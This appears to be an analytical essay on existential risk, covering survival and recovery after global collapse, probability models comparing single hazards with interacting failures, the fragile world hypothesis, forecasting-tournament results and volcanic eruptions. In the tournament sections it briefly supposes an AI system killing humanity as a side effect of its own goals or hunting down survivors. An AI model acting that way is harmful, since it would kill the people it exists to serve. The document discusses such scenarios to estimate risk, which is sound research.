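Part of her argument is that survivors would have what she calls a grace period, because shops and warehouses would still contain food and tools. In the mildest case, she expects these supplies to last a reduced population one to ten years. During that time, people could learn to farm, fish and clean their water.

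Modern people may lack the skills they would need to survive. In the nineteenth century, more than 100 well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic. They did not know how to hunt there, though the Inuit had lived in the region for generations. Rodriguez gives similar examples of expeditions that perished in much milder conditions in Australia and Florida. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and she expects that more than 50 million would have the knowledge and resources to carry on. That knowledge would be less useful if the climate changed, because knowing one set of crops and seasons may be little help with another.

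The survivors would also live in many separate places. If n groups each have a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

P(all groups die out) = qⁿ

Rodriguez applied this formula to eight million survivors, using a very pessimistic 99% chance that any one group would die out.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
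| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 92% |

The larger the groups, the harder it is to believe that each has a 99% chance of disappearing completely. The assumption that their fates are independent is weaker, because the groups, like the warehouse generators, could all fail from the same cause. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a shared danger, such as a disease that everyone caught before the collapse, kills every group. With 800 groups, the chance of extinction rises from one in 3,000 to about 5%, and splitting the survivors into more groups would not reduce that shared risk.

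However, collapse would remove many of the links through which failures spread, such as trade, air travel and shared power grids. A cascade may therefore be much more likely to end a global civilisation than to kill its last survivors. Blocked sunlight or a contaminated environment would still affect separate groups at the same time.

### How few people are enough?

A "minimum viable population" is the smallest isolated population with a high chance, generally above 90%, of surviving for many generations. Baum and colleagues report estimates for humans ranging from 150 to 40,000, and some researchers doubt that any fixed number makes sense. The low estimates draw partly on evidence that as few as 70 people may have founded the populations of the Americas and of Polynesia.

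Those founders are imperfect models for disaster survivors because they arrived with skills suited to their way of life, and nobody knows how many similar groups left no descendants. Rodriguez gives another example of a small founding population. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This population has higher rates of several genetic diseases but still grew rapidly, which shows that inbreeding need not be fatal. The example is weaker evidence about surviving famine or isolation, because their ancestors lived among much larger populations and could trade with them.

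The total number of survivors worldwide can also be misleading. Eight thousand people in one fertile valley might have good prospects, but the same number spread across 80 distant bunkers might die out unless the groups could find one another, and they might avoid contact for fear of disease. A bad harvest, a storm or fighting could still wipe out a population large enough to avoid serious inbreeding.

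### What past collapses can show

Roman's *Theories and Models* explains that the historian Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity. By that definition, an empire can collapse while most of its people live on under simpler governments. This kind of collapse differs from a sudden failure to supply most people's material needs, so a count of fallen empires does not measure how often that disaster has happened on a small scale.

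Societies have recovered from terrible losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to recover. In Hiroshima, trains were running again within days of the atomic bombing, and the population recovered in roughly a decade. Recovery can also be very slow. The city of Rome did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

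Archaeology provides more systematic evidence. *How long until recovery after collapse* (Jehn, 2024) describes a study by Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates to estimate population changes over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Societies that declined more often recovered faster. If that pattern reflects learning, modern societies may recover slowly because they have had little practice at it.

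None of these cases shows how the world would recover if every region collapsed together. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and medieval Europe kept its farms, animals and tools. Survivors of a global collapse today would lose the industrial farming that feeds most people, but they would have printed books, better crops and the knowledge that germs cause disease. A selection effect also limits what we can learn from history, because nobody would be here to study a past collapse that had ended the species.

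### The case for rebuilding

A collapse can be long without being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover, and adds that recovery need not restore today's institutions. A civilisation that rebuilt after 2,000 years, with different governments and machines, would have recovered.

Jehn estimated how long each stage might take if survivors had to start again as hunter-gatherers:

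| Transition | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to established farming | About 2,000 years |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | About 2,500 years |
| Pre-industrial society to modern industry | About 500 years |

The total recovery time is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn combined typical cases from different places, so no actual society followed this timetable. He also assumed favourable conditions, including a stable, warm climate. The figures estimate how long recovery might take if it happens, but not how likely it is.

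Farming seems the easiest part of civilisation to recover. Humans went most of their history without farming, perhaps because the climate was too cold or unstable. But survivors would know that farming works, and might still have seeds improved by thousands of years of farming. Baum and colleagues tentatively consider it much less likely that humanity would never farm again than that farming would survive the catastrophe. The obstacles would include damaged soil, depleted phosphorus for fertiliser and a climate altered by greenhouse gases.

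The second transition, to complex societies, has happened many times, largely independently in China, Europe and the Americas. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, although China, India, Greece and Rome had all supported advanced scholarship and extensive trade. Some historians emphasise Britain's expensive labour and cheap coal, and others its scientific culture and institutions. If industrialisation required a rare combination of all these, survivors might wait a very long time for it to happen again. We can't tell from a single case whether it was almost inevitable or a fluke.

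### The case for doubt

People have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels and mined the richest ores. Survivors could salvage much of the metal, already refined, from ruined cities, but energy would be harder to replace. They could use wind and water power, and could smelt iron with charcoal as people did before coal, but charcoal takes large amounts of wood. Baum and colleagues expect later civilisations to be smaller than this one, mainly because of lost fossil fuels, though without much confidence. In a rough sketch that they did not base on calculations, they treated recovery and permanent loss as about equally likely if industry disappeared.

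The surviving population might not grow back. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an online essay, draws on work by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, and by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that rapid population growth is not automatic. Geruso and Spears also argue that technical progress depends on having enough people. At 1% growth a year, 80 million survivors would become eight billion in about 460 years, but at 0.1% it would take about 4,600. However, today's low birth rates are found mostly in richer societies with contraception and pensions, which survivors might lack.

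Another question in the essay is whether people would rediscover modern science. Engineers can already store data for very long periods in quartz glass or dried DNA, but a farmer with no electricity could not read it. Few researchers have studied how to make an archive that people with a different language and simple tools could find, understand and want to use.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapses over 1,000 years. In one of their ten scenarios, a society uses up its resources in 240 years and lies dormant for 100. After each collapse it recovers a tenth of its original resources, which last only 24 years, so it is active for about 38% of the millennium. If it recovered half its resources each time, it would be active for 60%. Across the scenarios, the rate at which a society uses resources and the share it recovers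 had the most consistent influence. However, Blanco and colleagues assumed these values without observations to base them on. Their equations also restart society after every collapse, so they cannot be used to estimate the chance that a collapse is permanent.

The evidence that people would survive and farm after a global catastrophe is stronger than the evidence that they would rebuild industry. If interacting failures did cause an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of industrial civilisation would therefore be more plausible than everyone dying within a few decades.

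### Latent risk

Survivors with enough food would still face latent risks that the collapse had made active. An infected cut, usually a minor problem with antibiotics, could become serious without them, and a prolonged drought would be more dangerous to an isolated village than to a country that can import grain. Nuclear power stations could melt down if nobody was left to run them, though Rodriguez doubts that the radiation would be widespread enough to cause extinction. Solar geoengineering would be another latent risk if people came to depend on it and then had to stop.

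Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "latent risk" differently, to mean harm that large numbers of people cause without realising it because the damage is delayed or indirect. For example, builders used asbestos widely before anyone knew it caused disease. That harm was already happening and was hidden only from the people causing it, whereas the risk from losing antibiotics is well known but does little harm while the supply lasts.

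The 1977 Tenerife airport disaster is a small-scale example of one disaster weakening the defences against another. A terrorist attack at another airport diverted aircraft to Tenerife, where the congestion prevented controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two planes then collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The attack contributed to the collision by removing a safeguard that would normally have prevented it.

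After a collapse, latent risk would compete with recovery. Suppose that in each century survivors have a small probability r of rebuilding industry and a small probability d of dying out. If these stay constant, then:

P(they rebuild before dying out) ≈ r/(r + d)

| Chance of rebuilding per century | Chance of dying out per century | Chance that they rebuild first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
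| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

A 2% chance per century implies an average wait of 5,000 years, the same as Jehn's estimate. The 0.1% chance of dying out is close to what Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered a likely upper bound on natural extinction rates. That bound is based on people who lived for most of their history without advanced technology, which is encouraging, but they did not have to cope with a ruined environment or the pathogens and weapons of a previous civilisation. If survivors could never replace the lost fuels, r would be zero, and more time would not help. If they could, preserving seeds, tools and readable instructions would improve their chances by shortening the period in which another disaster could kill them.

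## Which is likelier, one direct hazard or several interacting failures?

Four claims support the view that one direct hazard is more likely, and four support interacting failures. Some of these claims concern only extinction, so they are weaker if the existential catastrophe is a permanent collapse that leaves people alive.

### The argument for direct hazards

People who expect a single hazard to be the likelier route to extinction argue that:

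- Extinction requires killing people everywhere, which few things could do except a very powerful hazard.
- Cascades weaken as they spread, because they destroy the systems that carry them.
- No past systemic crisis came close to causing extinction.
- One disaster is likelier than two at once.

The need to reach everyone counts against cascades, since most of them spread through trade, travel or power lines that some people live without. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that people would have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. But most single hazards would also have difficulty reaching everyone. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament argued that millions of people live so remotely that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others thought an AI system might kill everyone as a side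 effect, for example by cooling the planet for its own purposes. The need to reach everyone therefore favours only hazards that cover the whole planet or can pursue survivors, and the argument depends on how likely those hazards are.

The claim that cascades weaken is partly right. An infection cannot travel by air once airlines stop flying, and a bank run ends when the banks have closed. Suppose each failure triggers 1.5 others on average, and that this number is proportional to the links still working. Losing a third of the links lowers it to 1, and the cascade stops growing. But the links also carry supplies. When ships stay in port, they stop delivering grain as well as spreading disease, so people who relied on the grain can starve after the cascade has ended. Deaths could therefore run into the billions, though mostly among people who depend on trade.

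The historical record is less informative than it looks. The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 both fell far short of threatening extinction, but the world economy has been this closely connected for only a few decades. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a simple rule for estimating the yearly probability of something that has not happened in n years:

yearly probability ≈ 1/(3n)

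This rule gives about one in 600,000 for human extinction, based on a 200,000-year record, and about one in 230 for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper. The nuclear figure is much higher only because the record is shorter, and the rule would give a similar figure for a global economy of about the same age. Written history also includes no single hazard that nearly ended the species, so it is little reason to favour either route.

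Ord argues in *The Precipice* that one risk is more likely to strike than two or more at once. The probability that two disasters both happen can't be higher than the probability that either one happens, because the first case is included in the second. But a rare combination can still account for most of the extinction risk if it is much deadlier than each disaster on its own.

### Testing the coincidence claim

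Suppose that a war and a pandemic each have a 1% chance of happening this century. Either one has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction if it happens alone, and the two together have a 10% chance. These numbers are invented. If the hazards are independent, their contributions to the risk of extinction are:

one hazard alone: 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002%

both hazards: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001%

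The single-hazard cases are twice as likely, as Ord's argument suggests. Now suppose that each hazard still has a 1% chance overall, but that either one raises the other's probability to 30%:

one hazard alone: 2 × 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0014%

both hazards: 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03%

The joint case is now about 21 times as likely as the single-hazard cases. In general, let q be the chance of the other hazard once one has struck, a the chance of extinction from one hazard alone, and b the chance from both. Then:

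risk from both ÷ risk from one alone = q × b ÷ [2 × (1 − q) × a]

The result of this formula depends on how much one hazard raises the chance of the other and how much deadlier they are together. The hazards' own probability enters only when they are independent, because q then equals it.

| Chance of the other hazard (q) | Extinction from one (a) | Extinction from both (b) | Risk from one alone | Risk from both |
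|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.1% | 10% | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0014% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.0014% | 0.003% |
| 1% (independent) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002% | 0.0001% |

If the combination is a hundred times deadlier than either hazard alone, the two routes are equally likely when q is about 2%. A war that only doubled the chance of a pandemic would be enough to make them equal.

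Having more hazards also favours combinations, because ten independent hazards form 45 pairs. With the original probabilities, cases with exactly one hazard would contribute about 0.009% and cases with exactly two about 0.04%. This assumes that every pair is as deadly as the war and the pandemic, which is doubtful. An asteroid impact and a bloom of poisonous algae, for example, might do little more harm together than the asteroid would alone.

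Timing, by contrast, lowers the joint risk, because two disasters in the same century may be decades apart and the world could recover in between. If each leaves the world weakened for ten years, two independent disasters overlap only about a fifth of the time, which reduces the joint risk from 0.001% to 0.0002%. If the damage lasts for centuries, or if one disaster triggers the other, they are much more likely to overlap.

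A single very deadly hazard would change the comparison more than any of these adjustments. Suppose a third hazard has a 0.1% chance of happening but a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. It would contribute 0.05%, more than the 0.03% from the linked war and pandemic. Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI is over 300 times the linked pair's contribution, although it also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction. Anyone who accepts an estimate that large for a hazard acting alone will conclude that most of the risk is direct, however strongly the lesser hazards are linked.

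Nobody has good evidence for q, a or b. Researchers can study how often wars follow epidemics, but they have no modern case in which one global catastrophe led to another, and no observations from which to estimate b. A review of Ord's *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that with so little hard evidence, a sceptical reader could put the total risk at one in 1,000 instead of one in six. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, and a change in b/a of that size would be enough to reverse most of the comparisons above.

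If a war always led to a fatal pandemic, q would be 100%, but the catastrophe would count as direct because the war would be enough to cause it by itself. Interacting failures therefore contribute most when one hazard makes another much more likely but not certain.

### The argument for interacting failures

Small shocks happen more often than large ones, so they have more chances to start a catastrophe. According to estimates collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, an asteroid at least one kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least five kilometres wide about once in six million. If an asteroid at least five kilometres wide had a 50% chance of causing extinction, those at least one kilometre wide, which hit twelve times as often, would pose the same total risk with an average chance of about 4% per impact.

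Frequent, smaller shocks pose less extinction risk overall than rare, larger ones if the chance of extinction per shock falls faster than the frequency rises. Some researchers think a one-kilometre impact would not even cause a global catastrophe. Frequent shocks also leave evidence of how dangerous they are. If a kind of shock has struck 1,000 times without causing a collapse, and conditions have not changed, the chance of collapse from each is probably below 0.3%. Conditions have changed for solar storms, however. Baum notes that a moderate storm did practically no harm before industrialisation, whereas the 1859 storm disrupted telegraphs and a similar one today could disable power grids. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years.

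One hazard can also make another more likely. Baum describes seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space struck the Earth and prompted some military reaction. Objects that explode with the force of a nuclear weapon arrive every few years or decades, and officials could mistake one for an attack. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with a US early-warning radar site in Alaska, and the military suspected Soviet jamming. None of these incidents caused a war. They show that a link exists, but not that it is strong enough to raise the chance of war from 1% to 2%.

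A disaster can also make another hazard less likely. Countries that had lost their laboratories and computer-chip factories would find it harder to engineer a pathogen or build advanced AI. So q can be lower than the hazard's usual probability, and a calculation that included only the links that raise it would overestimate the joint risk.

The claim that some hazards are deadly only in combination depends on who survives each one. Suppose that two disasters would each leave 5% of humanity alive. If the same people would survive either one, such as farmers on remote islands, about 400 million survive both. If the survivors of one are no safer than anyone else from the other, only about 20 million do. A combination is worst when each disaster kills the people who would have survived the other. For example, a pandemic might kill islanders who could have fed themselves through a nuclear winter.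 Two disasters that both act by stopping trade are less likely to combine in this way, because people who do without trade would be relatively safe from both.

Even 20 million survivors are far more than a viable population needs, so b could be small for extinction even when a combination kills nearly everyone. It could be much larger for permanent collapse, since the survivors might never rebuild industry.

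### Manheim's fragile world hypothesis

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a society could itself become the main source of danger, whereas the arguments so far have treated hazards as separate events that strike it. He builds on Bostrom, who compared inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better governed.

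Manheim thinks that enough white and grey balls could have the same effect as a black one. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. His reasoning starts with a system that needs all of its parts. If each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, then:

P(the system fails) = 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

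A system that fails when any one part fails has about a 3% chance of failing in a year if it has three parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. With 100 such parts, the chance is 63%. Manheim's example of a simple system is an old family farm. It needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and draught animals, and it could borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of these. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, computer chips and software on distant servers, and a server failure can affect many farms at once.

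A company has some reason to protect itself, but the most it can lose is its own existence, so it will spend less on safety than the wider damage would justify. It may also not know what it depends on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety can make matters worse. If it makes small failures rare, engineers have longer to build new systems on top of a hidden weakness, and more of those systems will fail when the weakness appears.

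Fragility leads to large-scale collapse only under certain conditions. People must be unable to go back to simpler technology, complexity must outgrow their ability to repair or replace systems before a failure occurs, and failures must either spread or share a cause. Manheim also lists three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- New technology keeps trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport.
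- Economic growth never produces such abundance that everyone can easily afford backups.
- Fragility remains hard to find, so that some failures always come as a surprise.

Computer networks look like a counterexample, because they are highly complex but keep working when individual machines fail. Manheim replies that engineers designed them to tolerate faults, but only the kinds they expected. Ecosystems are complex and resilient without a designer, which he attributes to their diversity, since several species can often do the same job in different ways. Engineers tend to remove this kind of duplication because it is inefficient.

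These replies show that complex technology is not automatically resilient, but not that it must become ever more fragile. The formula also overstates the risk when parts have substitutes. For example, a dairy farmer who loses access to stock-control software can count the feed by hand. Manheim gives evidence that industries share suppliers and that older skills disappear, but does not measure fragility over time.

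The word "indefinitely" further limits what the hypothesis implies, because a collapse that became almost certain over 10,000 years might still be unlikely this century. Manheim's argument also ends with collapse, and whether survivors would rebuild is a separate question. The argument still gives a reason to expect q to be high for failures within a connected economy, because one shared supplier can make several systems fail together.

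### What humanity's survival shows

The length of human history gives the best available limit on some direct risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to estimate that the chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and, with modest confidence, below one in 87,000, or about 0.7% and 0.1% a century. When they started the record two million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*, the modest-confidence bound fell to one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century, the same as Ord's estimate for all natural risks.

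The bound covers unidentified natural hazards, as well as combinations of natural hazards that humans repeatedly faced, such as an eruption during a drought. Other species provide a check on it. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, far below even the modest-confidence bound based on 200,000 years of human survival, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

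Humanity's long history counts against a high extinction rate, even though only survivors can study their own survival. One might object that people would find a long history behind them even if their ancestors had been extremely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with models in which a species must reach some further stage, such as science, before it can examine its past. If a species typically died out after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop, the few lucky species that developed science would mostly have done so after about 1,000 years, so they would look back on a short history. The objection succeeds only if science could hardly ever develop early, for example if it required a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

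None of this applies to new technologies, because having survived before nuclear weapons existed is not evidence that a species can survive them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been at least one in 3,000, more than four times their upper bound on the natural rate.

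Baum argues that the bound also has little bearing on natural hazards in the modern world. Early humans had no power grid for a solar storm to damage and no missiles to launch after a false alarm. A pathogen that might once have killed an isolated group and left no trace could now spread around the world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that human activity can worsen natural risks, but think the bound is still a useful baseline. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year should be able to explain how modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14.

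Baum also objects that the bound applies to extinction, not to the collapse of civilisation. People have survived for 200,000 years, but civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 and global industrial civilisation for far less. An event that would have killed only some hunter-gatherers could bring down an industrial society. The bound implies that purely natural extinction, one class of direct risk, is unlikely, but it does not show whether human-made hazards or natural hazards that interact with modern systems are more dangerous.

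### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most detailed record of what people believed about these risks. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate risks and try to persuade one another. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

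The institute asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. The table shows median forecasts for 2100. The last column is the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median, which gives only a rough idea of how often the forecasters expected a catastrophe to end in extinction.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
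| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Non-human causes, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| Any cause, experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, suggests that AI ranked highest for extinction because it could hunt down survivors. This fits the claim that a hazard is more likely to cause extinction if it can reach everyone.

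The forecasts do not include an estimate of P(direct | E). The superforecasters' extinction figures for the separate causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. The remainder could equally come from interacting failures or from hazards missing from the list. The method may also explain some of the gap, because participants gave the total separately and medians of different questions need not add up. The institute also collected the pathogen forecasts later, in a one-off survey.

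*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over four months of discussion, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. According to a discussion of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

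The way the institute asked for probabilities may also have affected the estimates. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

Individual forecasts varied widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that some participants put the risk of extinction at exactly zero. Even without those answers, common ways of averaging the nuclear forecasts gave yearly risks between about one in 107,000 and one in 4,800. People who disagree this much about one hazard are unlikely to agree about how two hazards would combine.

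By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated progress in AI and were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance.

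The underestimate matters because many participants' forecasts of extinction depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Without that assumption, they had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%. Their low figures from 2022 are therefore poor evidence of what they would say now. However, the follow-up found no clear correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the early results do not show whether the more worried or the less worried participants are right.

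### Positions in between

Someone can accept parts of both arguments by separating the outcomes. Suppose that 80% of extinctions would be direct, because few cascades can reach everyone, but only 30% of permanent collapses would be. If s is the share of existential catastrophes that are extinctions, then:

P(direct | E) = 0.8 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s)

This is above one half only if s is more than 40%. So two people could agree about how each outcome would happen and still give opposite answers, if one expected survivors to rebuild nearly every time and the other did not.

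Some of the disagreement is only about labels. If governments weakened by war failed to contain a pathogen that they could otherwise have stopped, one side could name the pathogen as the cause and the other the weakened governments. Both sides might still agree on the probability of each event, and on the value of stronger governments and better vaccines.

In Sandberg's picture, some risks form a connected core and others lie separately at the outer edge, so the two arguments could both be right about different hazards. Food, finance, trade and politics would belong in the core. Hazards further out have fewer links, and researchers can study how a few of them combine, as with the war and the pandemic. Hazards such as stellar explosions lie at the far edge and have almost no links to anything else.

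A hazard can move between the edge and the core without itself changing. Solar storms were at the far edge until people built telegraphs and power grids, and have since moved towards the core. Stockpiling spare transformers, or building grids that can run in separate sections, would move solar storms part of the way back.

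## Volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and climate change as test cases

Some researchers think volcanoes, like solar storms, have become more dangerous because of what people have built. An eruption, a nuclear war or a warming climate can kill people directly or by ruining harvests, and each can also disrupt the trade, transport and governments that people depend on. For all three, the evidence is already thin for catastrophes much less severe than extinction.

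### Super-eruptions

Volcanologists grade eruptions on the volcanic explosivity index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. A VEI 8 "super-eruption" throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Jehn and colleagues point out that an eruption's effect on the climate depends more on the amount of sulphur it releases than on its volume. Sulphur gases that reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, turn into droplets that reflect sunlight for a year or more. If the droplets cooled the planet enough, harvests would fail on every continent.

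The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago is the best available test because *Homo sapiens* lived through it. It was roughly a thousand times the size of the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines. In the 1990s, some researchers proposed that Toba had caused a "volcanic winter" that nearly wiped out humanity.

Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, looked for signs of a volcanic winter in mud from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. Each year, a dark layer forms on the lake bed in the wetter months and a pale layer of algae forms in the cool dry season, so researchers can count the years. Cooler weather mixes the water more deeply, which brings up nutrients and thickens the pale layer.

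Toba's ash forms a band 0.3 millimetres thick in the lake's mud. The first pale layer above it is unusually thick for the previous 260 years, but no thicker than many from the decades that followed. The cooling and drought seem to have lasted 18 months at most. If the region had cooled by more than about 2°C, the lake would have mixed to the bottom and left visibly different mud. Park and colleagues found a chemical signal about a quarter as large as the full range in their samples. They concluded that Toba cooled the area by less than 1°C, with a most likely upper limit of about 0.5°C.

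Evidence from one tropical lake cannot show what happened everywhere. Park and colleagues also found that Toba erupted in the northern winter, when winds would have carried more of the droplets over the Northern Hemisphere, so Europe and Asia may have cooled more. But the near-extinction theory was largely about people in eastern Africa, where the lake is.

Climate models disagree about how much the Toba eruption cooled the planet. Estimates of the sulphur it released range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes, although ice cores suggest about 200 million. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to the unknown size of the sulphate droplets. In a dense cloud the droplets merge, and large droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner. Ten times as much sulphur can therefore cause much less than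 ten times as much cooling.

Model results also differ for smaller eruptions that left better records. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?*, studied the three largest eruptions of the past thousand years, measured by sulphur emitted. Tree rings suggest that northern summers cooled by about 1°C for one to three years after each. Most models gave stronger cooling, and one gave more than 5°C after the eruption of Samalas in 1257. When McGraw and Polvani ran a version of a model that matched the tree rings, rainfall stayed within its ordinary range almost everywhere. Some researchers suspect that tree rings understate the cold, because once a tree has almost stopped growing, a further drop in temperature doesn't show in its rings.

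Even 1°C of cooling can do serious harm. After Tambora erupted in 1815, crops failed across Europe, and Jehn and colleagues cite research that credits grain imports from Russia with preventing famine there.

The 2022 review *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* is much more pessimistic, concluding that a magnitude 7 eruption would probably cause a global catastrophe and that a magnitude 8 eruption could in the worst case lead to irreversible collapse or extinction. Tambora, a magnitude 7 eruption, killed far less than a tenth of humanity, though many more people now depend on distant farms and infrastructure. People with stone tools survived Toba, which is evidence against extinction. It is weaker evidence against permanent collapse, because no industrial society existed at the time.

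### Moderate eruptions at pinch points

*Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) argues that a much smaller eruption, of VEI 3 to 6, could become a global catastrophe if it happened at a "pinch point", where shipping lanes, air routes, undersea cables or important factories are concentrated near active volcanoes.

Their main example is Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland. Its VEI 4 eruption in 2010 closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo's eruption was about 100 times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 prices. Mani and colleagues identify seven pinch points:

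| Pinch point | Some of the volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group | The main producer of the most advanced computer chips |
| Border of China and North Korea | Paektu | Busy air routes between South Korea and Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Taal | Shipping and at least 17 undersea cables |
| Strait of Malacca | Merapi, Sinabung | A shipping lane that carries about 40% of world trade |
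| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius | Cables, ports and the Suez Canal |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Baker | Seattle's ports and airports |

Mani and colleagues chose these places by judgement, looking for regions where volcanoes lie near the systems they considered most critical. They published no scoring rule or cut-off, so another team might have added Tokyo, which an eruption of Mount Fuji could cover in ash. The list is a reasonable set of places to investigate, but it does not rank the world's volcanic risks.

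The harm Mani and colleagues describe is economic and logistical. They cite a 2006 earthquake off Taiwan that set off underwater landslides. The landslides cut nine cables in the Luzon Strait, which 11 ships took 49 days to repair. They also cite models in which VEI 6 eruptions close large areas of airspace. The estimated loss of world output over five years is up to $2.51 trillion for Merapi and $7.63 trillion for Rainier. The larger figure is a little under 2% of world output in that time, which would be a serious recession.

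They do not estimate how many people would die or explain how such losses would lead to mass death. Their comparison of the two eruptions also depends on measuring harm in money. Ranking the eruptions by deaths would reverse the order, because Pinatubo killed hundreds of people and Eyjafjallajökull killed nobody directly.

An eruption would probably have to stop food, fuel or fertiliser from reaching people for many months to become a global catastrophe. Ships that could not use the Strait of Malacca could sail through other Indonesian straits, and most ash clouds clear within days or weeks. A lasting loss of Taiwan's chip factories would be harder to make up for, but people would have time to ration the chips and machines they already had. A famine would follow only if governments also responded badly or another shock struck at the same time.

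The evidence that location matters is better. Jehn and colleagues, who include Mani, point to the 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga, the most intense that modern instruments have recorded. It cut the cables to Tonga but did little harm to the rest of the world, because it happened in the middle of the Pacific, far from critical infrastructure.

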